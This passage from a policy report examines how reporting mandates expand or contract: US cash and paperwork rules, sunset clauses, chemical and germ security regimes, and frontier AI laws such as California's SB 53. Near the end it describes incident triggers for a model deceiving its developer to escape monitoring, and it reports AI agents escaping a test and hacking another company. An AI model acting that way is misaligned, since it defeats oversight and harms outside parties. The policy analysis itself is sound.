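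A small merger can do serious damage in a small market. Wollmann later studied dialysis clinics, which treat patients with kidney failure. Two clinics in one town may be worth far less than $50 million, yet patients who need treatment several times a week can't easily go elsewhere. He found that the FTC usually intervened when a reportable purchase would have left a local area with too little competition, but almost never when the purchase was exempt. Indexing makes this worse, because the threshold rises every year that the economy grows, whether or not such towns get more clinics.

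The amount of cash in a transaction is also a weak sign of crime. In fiscal 2023, investigators opened about 3.4 per cent of the past decade's reports on transactions above $50,000 and 2.2 per cent of those below it. The type of business made a bigger difference, with investigators opening nearly 10 per cent of recent reports from money services businesses and less than 3 per cent of those from banks.

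In April 2025 FinCEN responded with a special order requiring some money services businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200, well below the national threshold of $10,000. A later order raised the figure to $1,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware*. Blankenship (2026) reports in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* that FinCEN used that figure again in September 2026 for certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico. The orders let FinCEN look for smaller sums where it suspects drug cartels are moving money, without increasing the number of reports across the country. However, a fixed national threshold offers a business limited protection if the agency can separately set a lower one for it.

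Bessent's plan would move in the other direction for ordinary bank customers. PYMNTS reported that the Treasury might consider how long a bank has known a customer as well as the amount of cash. A grocer who has deposited weekend takings at the same branch for twenty years is probably low risk whatever the threshold, but a money launderer could also keep an account open for years.

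## Do expiry dates, reviews and paperwork limits keep a mandate narrow?

Legislators can also require officials to justify keeping a mandate. They can set an expiry date, order a review, or require an agency to remove an old burden before adding a new one. Since 1980 the United States has put an expiry date on nearly every federal form, yet the official count of hours Americans spend on federal paperwork has grown about sevenfold. These measures have shortened or ended some reports, but they have seldom ended a duty that officials wanted to keep.

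### How the Paperwork Reduction Act works

The Paperwork Reduction Act, which Congress passed in 1980 and rewrote in 1995, applies whenever a federal agency carries out a "collection of information". This means asking ten or more people, companies or other bodies outside the federal government the same questions, or requiring them to keep the same records or make the same disclosures. The definition includes voluntary surveys as well as compulsory forms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (2024).

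An agency that wants to introduce a form must explain why it needs the information and estimate how many hours people will spend providing it. It publishes a notice and takes comments for 60 days. It then sends the form to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and publishes a second notice, which gives the public another 30 days to comment. OMB has 60 days to approve or reject the form. An approved form receives a control number, which the agency must display, and the approval lasts at most three years. To keep using the form after that, the agency must repeat the process.

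Nobody may be punished for ignoring a form that lacks a valid control number, but courts have refused to apply this protection where a statute itself creates the duty to provide the information. For example, they have rejected this defense from people who failed to file tax returns.

The three-year limit works like a sunset clause for each form, but few forms disappear because of it. Agencies have about 9,000 approved collections, and OMB completes more than 4,000 reviews a year, according to OMB's *Information Collection Budget of the United States Government 2018-2021* (2023). Lapsed approvals removed only about 57 million hours of paperwork over those four years, when the annual total was between 10 and 12 billion. Some of the lapses were mistakes. The Department of Homeland Security's total fell by 28.8 million hours in 2019 because of such lapses, then rose by about 29 million over the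 next two years as it renewed the approvals. The lapse figures exclude forms that agencies closed on time, which OMB counts as agency decisions.

### Forty years of paperwork hours

The official total rose from about 1.5 billion hours in 1980 to 10.5 billion in fiscal 2023, the latest year in OMB's *Tackling the Time Tax* (2024). OMB's running inventory, a slightly different measure, was 11.6 billion in March 2026, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Americans to Spend 11.6 Billion Hours Completing Federal Compliance Forms* (2026).

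Much of this growth came from changes in measurement. In 1989 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recalculated how long its forms take and added about 3.4 billion hours, according to GAO's *Paperwork Reduction* (1996). That revision accounts for more than 60 per cent of the increase between 1980 and 1995. In 2021 the Treasury revised its figures and removed about 2 billion hours, again with no change for the people filling in the forms.

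OMB separates these re-estimates from changes that new statutes require and changes that agencies choose to make.

| Fiscal year | Total (billion hours) | New statutes (million) | Agency decisions (million) | Re-estimates (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1.5 | – | – | – |
| 1995 | 6.9 | – | – | – |
| 2005 | 8.4 | +419 | +0.2 | +19 |
| 2016 | 11.4 | +647 | +1,099 | −149 |
| 2017 | 11.5 | +6 | +45 | +62 |
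| 2018 | 11.4 | +20 | +112 | −285 |
| 2019 | 11.0 | −170 | −199 | +23 |
| 2020 | 11.6 | +186 | +159 | +277 |
| 2021 | 10.0 | +25 | +327 | −1,988 |
| 2022 | 10.3 | +78 | about +30 | +256 |
| 2023 | 10.5 | +49 | +16 | +171 |

The table leaves out lapses. The 2022 figure for agency decisions is the change in the total minus the other categories in OMB (2023). The 2016 and 2017 figures, both from OMB (2020), cover only the agencies with the most paperwork, while later figures cover all agencies.

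Statutes caused nearly all the growth in 2005, when a new Medicare prescription drug benefit alone added 224 million hours. Agencies added more than statutes did in most later years. From 2016 to 2023, agency decisions added about 1.6 billion hours and new statutes about 0.8 billion, while re-estimates removed about 1.6 billion. But more than two-thirds of the agencies' increase came in 2016, and most of the 2021 increase came from pandemic programmes. OMB also counts a change under an existing statute as an agency decision, even if Congress required the information and left only the details to the agency, so the split exaggerates how much agencies expanded their mandates on their own initiative.

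In 1995 Congress set goals that would have cut the hours spent on federal paperwork by about 35 per cent by September 2001. The hours rose by about 9 per cent instead, according to GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2006). OMB calls its annual accounts of these hours a "budget", but an agency that exceeds its goal can keep issuing forms. Deliberate changes in the law or in agencies' requirements added hours every year from 1998 to 2005, about 1.4 billion in all. The total fell in 2003 and 2004 only because re-estimates lowered it by more than those changes added.

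Agencies had also made the goals easier to meet. In the month before the 1995 act took effect, the total rose by more than 8 per cent as they hurried forms through under the old procedure. This let them avoid the new 60-day comment period for a while and raised the starting point for cuts.

### What OMB's reviews have stopped

The best-documented success concerns truck drivers, who had to file a report after inspecting their vehicle each day, even if they found nothing wrong. About 95 per cent of the reports recorded no defects, according to the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. OMB's reviewers noticed this and pressed the Department of Transportation, which dropped the reporting requirement for defect-free vehicles but still required inspections. OMB reported that the department had found the change could cut the burden of one of the government's twenty most time-consuming sets of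 requirements by more than 80 per cent.

Such successes are a small part of OMB's review work. Stuart Shapiro, a regulation scholar cited by the Niskanen Center, roughly estimated in 2012 that OMB improved a few hundred of the few thousand collections it reviewed each year. Only 8.7 per cent of active collections had received any public comments at their last review. The Niskanen Center proposes letting approvals last up to five years, which could reduce the number of reviews by as much as 40 per cent and leave more time for the forms that matter. Extending expiry dates might lead to more cuts to paperwork if reviewers now spend most of their time on routine renewals.

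The act probably also deters agencies from submitting some forms to OMB. A new collection takes about nine months to go from a finished draft to approval, and agencies sometimes abandon the idea. Nobody knows how many hours this saves. The limit is also crude, because a long wait discourages useful questions as well as useless ones.

Agencies check their own forms much less strictly. Before a form goes to OMB, the agency's chief information officer must certify that it meets ten standards, including that it avoids unnecessary duplication. GAO examined 12 approved collections and found missing or incomplete evidence for 66 of 101 certifications. For all three IRS collections, the evidence on duplication was the same sentence: "We have attempted to eliminate duplication within the agency wherever possible."

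### Which duties escape

The act does not cover state laws, federal criminal investigations or some intelligence work. Congress can exempt a particular mandate, as it did for the cyber-incident reports that CISA will collect under CIRCIA. Multi-member commissions such as the SEC must submit their forms to OMB but can override a rejection by majority vote. OMB also can't repeal a statute that requires the information, though it can shorten the form.

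The ten-person trigger rarely exempts a mandate from review, even one aimed at a handful of large companies, because OMB's regulations treat any requirement in a generally applicable rule as affecting at least ten people. A federal railroad form expected to take six railroads two hours a year each still went through OMB review, according to the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activity Under OMB Review* (2024).

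In 1990 the Supreme Court held that OMB could not review rules that made companies give information to third parties, such as warnings to workers about dangerous chemicals. Congress did close this larger gap in 1995, when it rewrote the act to cover these disclosures.

### What happens when a law expires

Reporting requirements can continue even after the whole statute behind them expires. The Export Administration Act of 1979, the legal basis for American controls on dual-use goods, expired several times and was in force for only about nine months between August 1994 and August 2018. Each time it lapsed, the president declared a national emergency and continued the regulations under a separate law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The maximum fines were lower for much of that time, but exporters still had to apply for licences and file reports.

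The Federal Reports Elimination and Sunset Act of 1995 ended many reports, but agencies owed these to Congress, so the act is only indirect evidence about companies' duties. It abolished or changed roughly 200 reports by name and set a general expiry date, four years later, for regular reports on a long list that the clerk of the House had compiled in 1993. Congress postponed that date to May 2000 and saved many reports through separate laws on subjects including defence, foreign affairs and science. It is hard to establish exactly how many reports ended and how many Congress restored, because the act relied on the clerk's list and the later laws exempted reports in batches.

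The sunset ended the requirement for the Federal Reserve's twice-yearly report on monetary policy, among others. The Fed's chairman still testified that summer, and Congress restored the requirement in December 2000. The sunset had more force than a request to review the list would have had, because members who used a report had to notice that it had lapsed and pass a law to get it back.

Experience with other expiring laws suggests that they are usually renewed. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, Congress made 14 permanent in 2006 and extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020. At state level, the political scientist Richard Kearney found in 1990 that 36 states had adopted laws under which agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. Twelve had already repealed or suspended those laws, partly because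 the reviews took so much time. Texas kept its system and has used it to abolish about 40 agencies and merge or transfer about 50 more, over several hundred reviews since 1977.

Congress can also keep funding activities after their authorisation expires. By the Congressional Budget Office's count, it gave more than $500 billion to such activities in fiscal 2024. It still funds the OMB office that reviews paperwork, although that office's own authorisation for funding ran out in 2001.

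### Reviews that recommend and offsets that bind

A duty to review a mandate is weaker than an expiry date, because the mandate continues if nobody acts on the findings. California's AI law, for instance, requires an annual review of its definitions, but the reviewers can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

Whether a review cuts a reporting requirement depends largely on whether the reviewer can change it. A 1996 law requires American banking regulators to look for outdated or unnecessary rules at least once every ten years. During the review that ended in 2017, bankers complained about the quarterly accounts they send to those regulators and about the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions. The regulators controlled the quarterly form and shortened the version for small banks from 85 pages to 61, but the Treasury controlled the cash threshold, which did not change.

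Offset rules are stricter, at least on paper, because an agency must remove one burden before it can add another. The strongest results come from British Columbia, in Canada. In 2001 a new government counted every regulatory requirement in the province, set a target of cutting the number by a third within three years, and at first made ministries remove two requirements for each one they added. The count fell by 37 per cent by 2004, and the province was still holding it down in 2015, when Laura Jones of the Canadian Federation of Independent Business, a business lobby, described the programme as a model for the United States. But the count gave a signature the same weight as a month of record-keeping, so the work of complying may not have fallen by as much.

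Britain limited the cost of regulation rather than the number of rules. From 2011 ministers had to find savings to match the cost of new regulation, and by 2016 they had to find three pounds of savings for every pound of cost added. Such a limit is easy to meet if the officials bound by it can choose which costs count. The government chose to exclude some of the most expensive measures, including a large increase in the minimum wage, and the National Audit Office criticised these exclusions in 2016.

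President Trump ordered agencies in January 2017 to identify two existing rules for repeal for each new one. OMB's figures show little effect on paperwork. Agency decisions still added a net 72 million hours of paperwork in fiscal years 2018 to 2020, the three full fiscal years under the order. The order limited the cost of regulations, not the time spent on forms, so an agency could comply while asking for more information. Trump's second administration raised the ratio to ten to one in 2025, and *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* (Korte, 2026) reports on its further plans.

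### When a limit has force, and when it ends the wrong rule

An expiry date is most likely to narrow a mandate if the duty ends when nobody acts. The export controls did not meet this condition, because the president could use another power to keep them going. Federal chemical-security rules had no other power behind them and stopped when their authority lapsed in 2023. It also helps if whoever decides on renewal gains nothing from keeping the mandate. OMB is better placed to decide than an agency's own staff, though it needs enough time to refuse a routine request. Even under these conditions, a well-supported mandate will usually survive, as it should if the aim is to remove only duties that nobody can justify.

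The objection to expiry dates is that a useful rule can lapse because legislators are too busy or too divided to renew it. Each deadline also gives reporting companies a chance to demand concessions, because they only have to block a vote to end the rule. A rule against rare disasters is especially vulnerable once public attention fades, because legislators can't easily tell whether several years without a disaster mean that it is working or that it was never needed.

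Reports without an expiry date can also end through neglect. The Energy Information Administration, a federal statistics agency, last published its report on how much oil American storage sites can hold in May 2024. It then kept promising new release dates for almost two years before marking the report as discontinued in February 2026, according to dataindex.us' *Federal Data Terminations Tracker*. A sunset clause would at least have given the report's users a fixed date by which to object. Legislators can further reduce the risk of losing a report through neglect by requiring a published evaluation well before the deadline and allowing one short extension if they have not yet voted.

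## Have reporting rules aimed at catastrophes kept to catastrophes?

The closest precedents for AI reporting rules limited to extreme harm are five sets of rules that have required laboratories or chemical plants to report materials that could kill many people. Three are American and cover dangerous germs, terrorism at chemical plants, and chemical accidents. The other two cover chemical accidents in Europe and chemical weapons. Most of the five still cover roughly the hazard they were written for, and the American ones apply to fewer sites than they once did, but some of the five now require far more of each site.

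California's AI law defines a catastrophe partly by a number of deaths. In the five older regimes, officials or negotiators turned a general description of the hazard into a list.

| Regime | Original hazard | Listed items, first and latest | Sites, first and latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "select agents" | Germs and toxins that severely threaten public health | 42 (1997), 63 (2025) | About 1,000 expected (1996), 230 (2024) |
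| US chemical security | Chemicals that terrorists could release, steal or contaminate | About 300 (2007), none since the 2023 lapse | About 7,000 high-risk (2008), 3,200 (2023), none since |
| US accident-prevention plans | Chemicals whose sudden release could kill or seriously harm people | 140 plus explosives (1994), 140 (2026) | About 15,000 (1999), 11,700 (2024) |
| EU Seveso directives | Major fires, explosions and toxic releases | About 180 (1982), about 50 plus broad hazard categories (2012) | About 10,000 (2010), more than 12,000 in recent years |
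| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemicals usable as weapons | 43 (1997), 47 (2020) | About 5,000 industrial plants in recent years |

### Dangerous germs

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail. He had faked a laboratory's letterhead, but no law prohibited him from owning the bacteria (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). Congress responded in 1996 by ordering the health department to list germs and toxins that could severely threaten public health, and to regulate their transfer. When choosing what to list, officials had to consider how badly a germ or toxin harms people, how it spreads and whether vaccines or treatments exist.

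The first rule required a laboratory to register and file a form only when it sent or received a listed agent, so a laboratory that stored anthrax without transferring it had nothing to report. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) expected about 1,000 facilities to spend a total of 4,158 hours a year on this paperwork, or roughly four hours each (*Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Agents*, 1996).

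This gap mattered in 2001, when someone posted anthrax spores that infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI asked CDC which laboratories held the bacteria, and CDC's list was probably incomplete. In 2002 Congress extended the duty to anyone who possessed a listed agent. Laboratories also had to meet security standards, accept inspections and have the FBI check their staff's records. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reported that the new rules were expected to cost each institution between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. Because a laboratory must win approval before it can work with an agent, the system is now as much a licensing system as a reporting mandate.

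In 2002 Congress also extended the rules to animal and plant diseases. Morse notes that economic damage and trade mattered most in choosing these. By January 2025 the list had 63 entries. Of these, 44 concerned human health, up from 42 in 1997, although the contents of that part had changed. The other 19 came from the decision to protect farming, which was a real change of purpose. But an animal disease can still be a financial catastrophe. Britain's foot-and-mouth outbreak in 2001 cost about £8 billion.

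Scientists complained that the same controls applied to mild agents as to the deadliest. In 2009 a federal advisory board recommended shortening the list or dividing it by risk, and the government did some of both. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) removed or excluded 13 agents and toxins and added three, including the SARS virus. It put 11 in a new top tier, Tier 1, to which the agriculture department added two animal viruses. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents had to install intrusion alarms and keep assessing their staff's suitability. The new tier did little to lighten the rules for everything below it. In 2024, 52 per cent of registered sites held a Tier 1 agent, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, which CDC and the agriculture department jointly run.

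The law requires a review of the list every two years, but a change can take much longer. Officials first asked for comments on the latest removals in March 2020, and the removals took effect in January 2025. USDA's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) explains the removal of five agents: three species of *Brucella* (livestock bacteria that can infect people), a horse virus and a plant disease. *Brucella* would make a poor weapon against herds because it takes a high dose to cause disease and spreads slowly between modern farms. Of the comments on *Brucella*, 44 supported removing all three species and two opposed removing at least one.

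The agencies had proposed new laboratory duties along with the removals. When commenters objected to many of these duties, the agriculture department went ahead with the removals alone, and CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2024) left its other proposals for a separate rule. But CDC did move Nipah virus, which kills a large share of the people it infects, into Tier 1. CDC-supervised laboratories registered the three *Brucella* species more often than any other agents, so removing them could reduce the number of sites by more than one would expect from five deletions. The number of sites had already fallen from 291 in 2015 to 230 in 2024.

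### Did the germ rules hold back harmless research?

The *Brucella* case is good evidence for the critics. USDA acknowledged that its restrictions had "effectively prohibited" vaccine trials in which animals catch the disease naturally. Few couriers would carry the bacteria, so laboratories struggled to share samples. Valley fever, a lung disease common in the American Southwest, is a similar case. Research on the fungus that causes it increased after the fungus came off the list in 2012.

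The evidence on deadlier germs is weaker. A study by Dias and colleagues, which Morse discusses, compared the number of research papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002.

| Subject | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax (regulated) | 17 | 3 | −82% |
| Ebola (regulated) | 14 | 6 | −57% |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | −35% |

Output per dollar also fell for *Klebsiella*, a common hospital germ, which suggests that research was becoming more expensive anyway. After allowing for this, output per dollar still fell by about 73 per cent for anthrax and about 34 per cent for Ebola. But funding for both rose steeply after the 2001 attacks, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money may spend it less productively. The number of papers on both germs rose. In a later survey, 93.4 per cent of researchers said governments should regulate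 these agents, though many worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

### Security at chemical plants

The US chemical-security rules, which began in 2007, had two stages. A site that held more than a set quantity of a listed chemical had to send the Department of Homeland Security a screening report, usually within 60 days. The department used these reports to identify high-risk sites, and only those had to write a security plan and accept inspections. Tens of thousands of sites filed a screening report over the years. About 3,200 counted as high-risk when the programme lapsed, according to NAM's *DHS Says Congress Should Restore Chemicals Program*.

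Farmers helped narrow the programme at the start. The department's draft list covered anyone with 7,500 pounds of propane, which many farms store for heating. After objections, it raised the threshold to 60,000 pounds, and it soon excused farms from screening until further notice. Congress had already exempted public water systems, although many store chlorine. Critics thought this exemption left out some of the most dangerous sites near cities.

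Congress renewed the programme four times, as HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* reports. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years. But Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023), and the programme's authority expired on July 28. Sites no longer had to report their chemicals, and the government could no longer inspect the sites or enforce their security plans.

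The companies that bore the burden did not push for this contraction. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* describes the industry's warnings against the lapse, and 3E, a chemical-safety information firm, found that trade associations still wanted the programme back. More than two years after the lapse, GAO urged the government to offer chemical companies a voluntary way to check their staff for terrorist ties, but the department disagreed. The president's budget for fiscal 2026 proposed cutting $40 million and 178 posts because the programme had ended, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment FY 2026 CISA Budget* (2026). Congress appears not to have revived the programme by late 2026.

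### Accident plans that change with the president

A separate American programme covers chemical accidents. In 1990, six years after the Bhopal gas leak, Congress told EPA to list chemicals whose sudden release could cause death, injury or serious harm to health or the environment. The agency chose 77 toxic and 63 flammable substances, plus high explosives. A plant that holds more than a threshold amount of any of them must work out its worst-case accident, plan how to prevent it, and send EPA a risk management plan at least every five years.

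The early changes were cuts, starting in 1998, when EPA dropped explosives from its list. A year later Congress exempted propane and other fuels that a site burns or sells at retail. The same law restricted public access to the worst-case scenarios, because security officials feared that terrorists would use them to choose targets. EPA has not added a chemical since, and the number of plants covered has fallen by more than a fifth.

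Those plants' duties have been much less stable. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026) describes four changes in direction in nine years. In January 2017, EPA under President Obama issued a rule that required independent audits after accidents and made some industries study safer technology. The first Trump administration withdrew many of these duties in 2019, before most had taken effect. In 2024 the Biden administration restored and extended them. It also required some plants to adopt at least one practicable safety measure, which went beyond reporting to regulate conduct. Most of the 2024 requirements were not due until May 2027.

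In February 2026 EPA proposed to undo much of the 2024 rule, including parts on safer technology (EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026)). The proposal covered 14 issues and was still pending in August, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). The 2024 rule stays in place until EPA finishes the repeal. Through all these changes, the programme has remained focused on chemical accidents.

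EPA's list of chemicals may be too narrow. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The depot had filed an accident plan for its ammonia, but the explosion came from ammonium nitrate, which was not on EPA's list and still isn't. Ammonium nitrate was on the security programme's list, and the depot held hundreds of times the threshold amount, but it had never filed a screening report and nobody had noticed.

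### Europe widens after disasters

In July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud of dioxin over nearby towns. In 1982 the European Community adopted a directive requiring companies to tell the authorities about substances and processes that could cause a major accident. Governments tightened the directive in 1987, after the Bhopal gas leak, and again in 1988, after a warehouse fire near Basel poisoned the Rhine.

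The 1996 version replaced most of the long list with categories such as "toxic" and "highly flammable". It kept two tiers. Sites above a lower quantity must notify the authorities and adopt an accident-prevention policy, while those above a higher quantity must also submit a detailed safety report. A company can't escape by holding several chemicals in amounts just below their thresholds, because the rules add together substances with the same kind of hazard. A site is covered if

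$$\frac{q_1}{Q_1} + \frac{q_2}{Q_2} + \dots \geq 1$$

where each *q* is the amount on site and each *Q* is the threshold for that substance. The lower thresholds are 10 tonnes for chlorine and 50 tonnes for ammonia. A plant with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so it must report.

Three more accidents led the EU to widen its directive in 2003: a cyanide spill from a Romanian mine, an explosion at a Dutch fireworks depot, and the Toulouse fertiliser explosion of 2001, which killed about 30 people. The amendments covered more mining waste and lowered or extended the thresholds for fireworks and ammonium nitrate. The current directive, from 2012, mainly adapted the categories to new EU rules on classifying chemicals, and also gave the public more information.

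Hazard categories cover chemicals that a fixed list would miss, but they also let the threshold for reporting shift over time. If the EU reclassifies a chemical as more toxic, a site that stores it may have to report without any change to the Seveso directive. But removing a substance that in practice can't cause a major accident requires new EU legislation.

### The treaty that changed once

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires governments to declare certain industrial activity each year, using reports from companies. It sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them, and sets higher reporting thresholds for the less dangerous, more widely used ones. A plant making a Schedule 3 chemical, one with large commercial uses, reports only if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year, while the threshold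 for some Schedule 2 chemicals is one kilogram.

The schedules did not change for 22 years. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. In November 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add four entries to Schedule 1, covering Novichok agents and another group of nerve agents, and the additions took effect in June 2020.

The treaty's amendment rules explain only part of that long stability. Changing the main text is hard because a single member can block a change by voting against it. But the schedules have a simpler procedure, under which a change recommended by the treaty's executive council takes effect unless a member objects within 90 days. A Soviet chemist had revealed the Novichok programme in the 1990s and published chemical structures in 2008, so governments could have used this procedure earlier. They seem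 not to have done so mainly because they lacked the will.

Leaving a chemical off the schedules also matters less than an omission from most lists, because the treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, listed or not. Chlorine is on no schedule, but its use as a weapon in Syria still broke the treaty. Negotiators could therefore keep the schedules short without making unlisted weapons legal.

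The treaty's schedules are short, but it also requires declarations from ordinary industrial plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of most unscheduled organic chemicals. The threshold is lower for some chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. These plants make up most of the roughly 5,000 that governments declare. Few will ever handle a weapon, but inspectors want to know about them because some could switch to making one.

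### What did the limiting?

Closed lists seem to have prevented gradual growth. The lists for both American chemical programmes hardly grew after their first few years, while Europe's categories can cover new substances automatically. But having a list did not stop Congress from adding animal and plant diseases in 2002.

Quantity thresholds probably did more to limit the number of sites, because a company can avoid the rules by holding less of a listed chemical. A water plant, for example, can switch from chlorine gas to bleach or take smaller deliveries. Some of the drop in the number of sites may therefore be the programme working, so the drop is not clear evidence of deregulation. Germs have no such threshold, since anyone with one vial can grow more, yet the number of laboratories fell too. This suggests that the cost of compliance can reduce a mandate's coverage without any change in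 the law.

The number of people with a stake in a rule explains some of the pattern. Few outsiders have a use for a laboratory's registration form, and the rules on germs have changed slowly, mostly at the request of specialists. Accident plans matter to refineries, unions and people who live next to chemical plants, and the rules on them have swung back and forth the most. But a mandate that matters to few people can also end because too few defend it. The security programme had the support of its own industry and nearly the whole House, and still ended because too few senators made it a priority.

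The largest expansions followed disasters of the kind each regime was meant to prevent, such as the anthrax letters and the Toulouse explosion. Ball fears that officials would use AI reports in unrelated political disputes, but they did not use the reports from these regimes that way. This is encouraging, but it hardly tests his argument, because a plan for a chlorine tank would be of little use in a dispute about schools or lawyers.

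### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Officials can list a dangerous pathogen such as anthrax before any laboratory works with it, but an AI developer may discover a dangerous capability only after training a model, or after a user finds a new way to prompt it. A threshold in computing operations measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do, so it is more like regulating storage tanks by size without knowing what they contain.

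Even a list of germs can fail to anticipate what scientists create. The government added the 1918 influenza virus to its list in 2005, the year scientists announced that they had reconstructed it, and added certain hybrids of the SARS and Covid-19 viruses in 2021. In both cases officials could recognise the danger because related or ancestral viruses had already killed people, but they may have no such record by which to judge an AI capability.

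Under the germ rules, a hospital or public-health laboratory that identifies a listed agent in a sample must tell the government. If it isn't registered, it must also either register, hand the sample over or destroy it. The Federal Select Agent Program received 1,484 such reports in 2024. A similar duty could apply to a developer that finds a dangerous capability. But a developer can find only the capabilities that somebody thought to test for, whereas a laboratory has established tests for a known set of germs.

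AI models are also harder to separate by use, which is why a teachers' union turns to the safety agency in Ball's scenario. A chemical plant can often fall below a threshold by taking smaller deliveries and still make the same product, but a developer that trains with less computing power may end up with a less capable model.

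## How have reporting rules for AI models changed since 2023?

A presidential order in October 2023 created the first American requirement to report on frontier models, which lasted less than fifteen months. Three states have since passed their own laws, though only California's was in force in early December 2026. All three laws keep the order's threshold of 10^26 computing operations and define catastrophe the same way, but the later ones require more from companies and subject more of what they report to checks.

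### Fifteen months of federal reporting

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

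No model publicly known at the time reached the main threshold. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, at about a fifth of it. The order also told the Commerce Department to set and update its own thresholds, which is the kind of delegated authority that worries Ball. Commerce did not use this authority to cover more models. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule that kept the 10^26 threshold and would require companies to report every quarter on training they had started or planned to start within six months. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

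President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the Commerce Department never finished the rule. Congress had not written the reporting requirement into a statute, so Trump could end it without legislation.

### How California's law shrank before it passed

California's legislature had meanwhile passed SB 1047, the bill that Ball used as his template. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test their models, keep the ability to shut them down promptly and pay for an audit every year (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The bill also placed duties on the companies that supply computing power, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

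Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting in part that it covered too little. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

The next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. Legislators had repeatedly narrowed the bill in response to opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An earlier draft let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covers. The final version gives nobody that power, and a state department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

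SB 53 sets two levels of requirements, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). Any developer of a frontier model must publish a short report when it releases one, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue, must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. In its release reports, it must also summarise its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

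The law's definition of catastrophic risk restricts both the cause and the size of the harm. The harm must come from a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The dispute over school lessons in Ball's scenario would fall well outside this definition.

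Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. There are four kinds of incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
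- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The first three reporting triggers require actual harm, the opposite of the GDPR's approach to data breaches. California's office is therefore unlikely to receive many trivial notices, but it could go years without receiving any report, even of serious near misses. State officials concluded that the law did not require a report when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

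Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot see these summaries or the incident reports, though the office will publish anonymised totals each year from 2027. The law sets penalties only for large developers, so the $1 million penalty does not apply to smaller companies that train frontier models, even though they must also report incidents.

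### New York copies, Illinois adds

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She wrote that the original "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the rewritten version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

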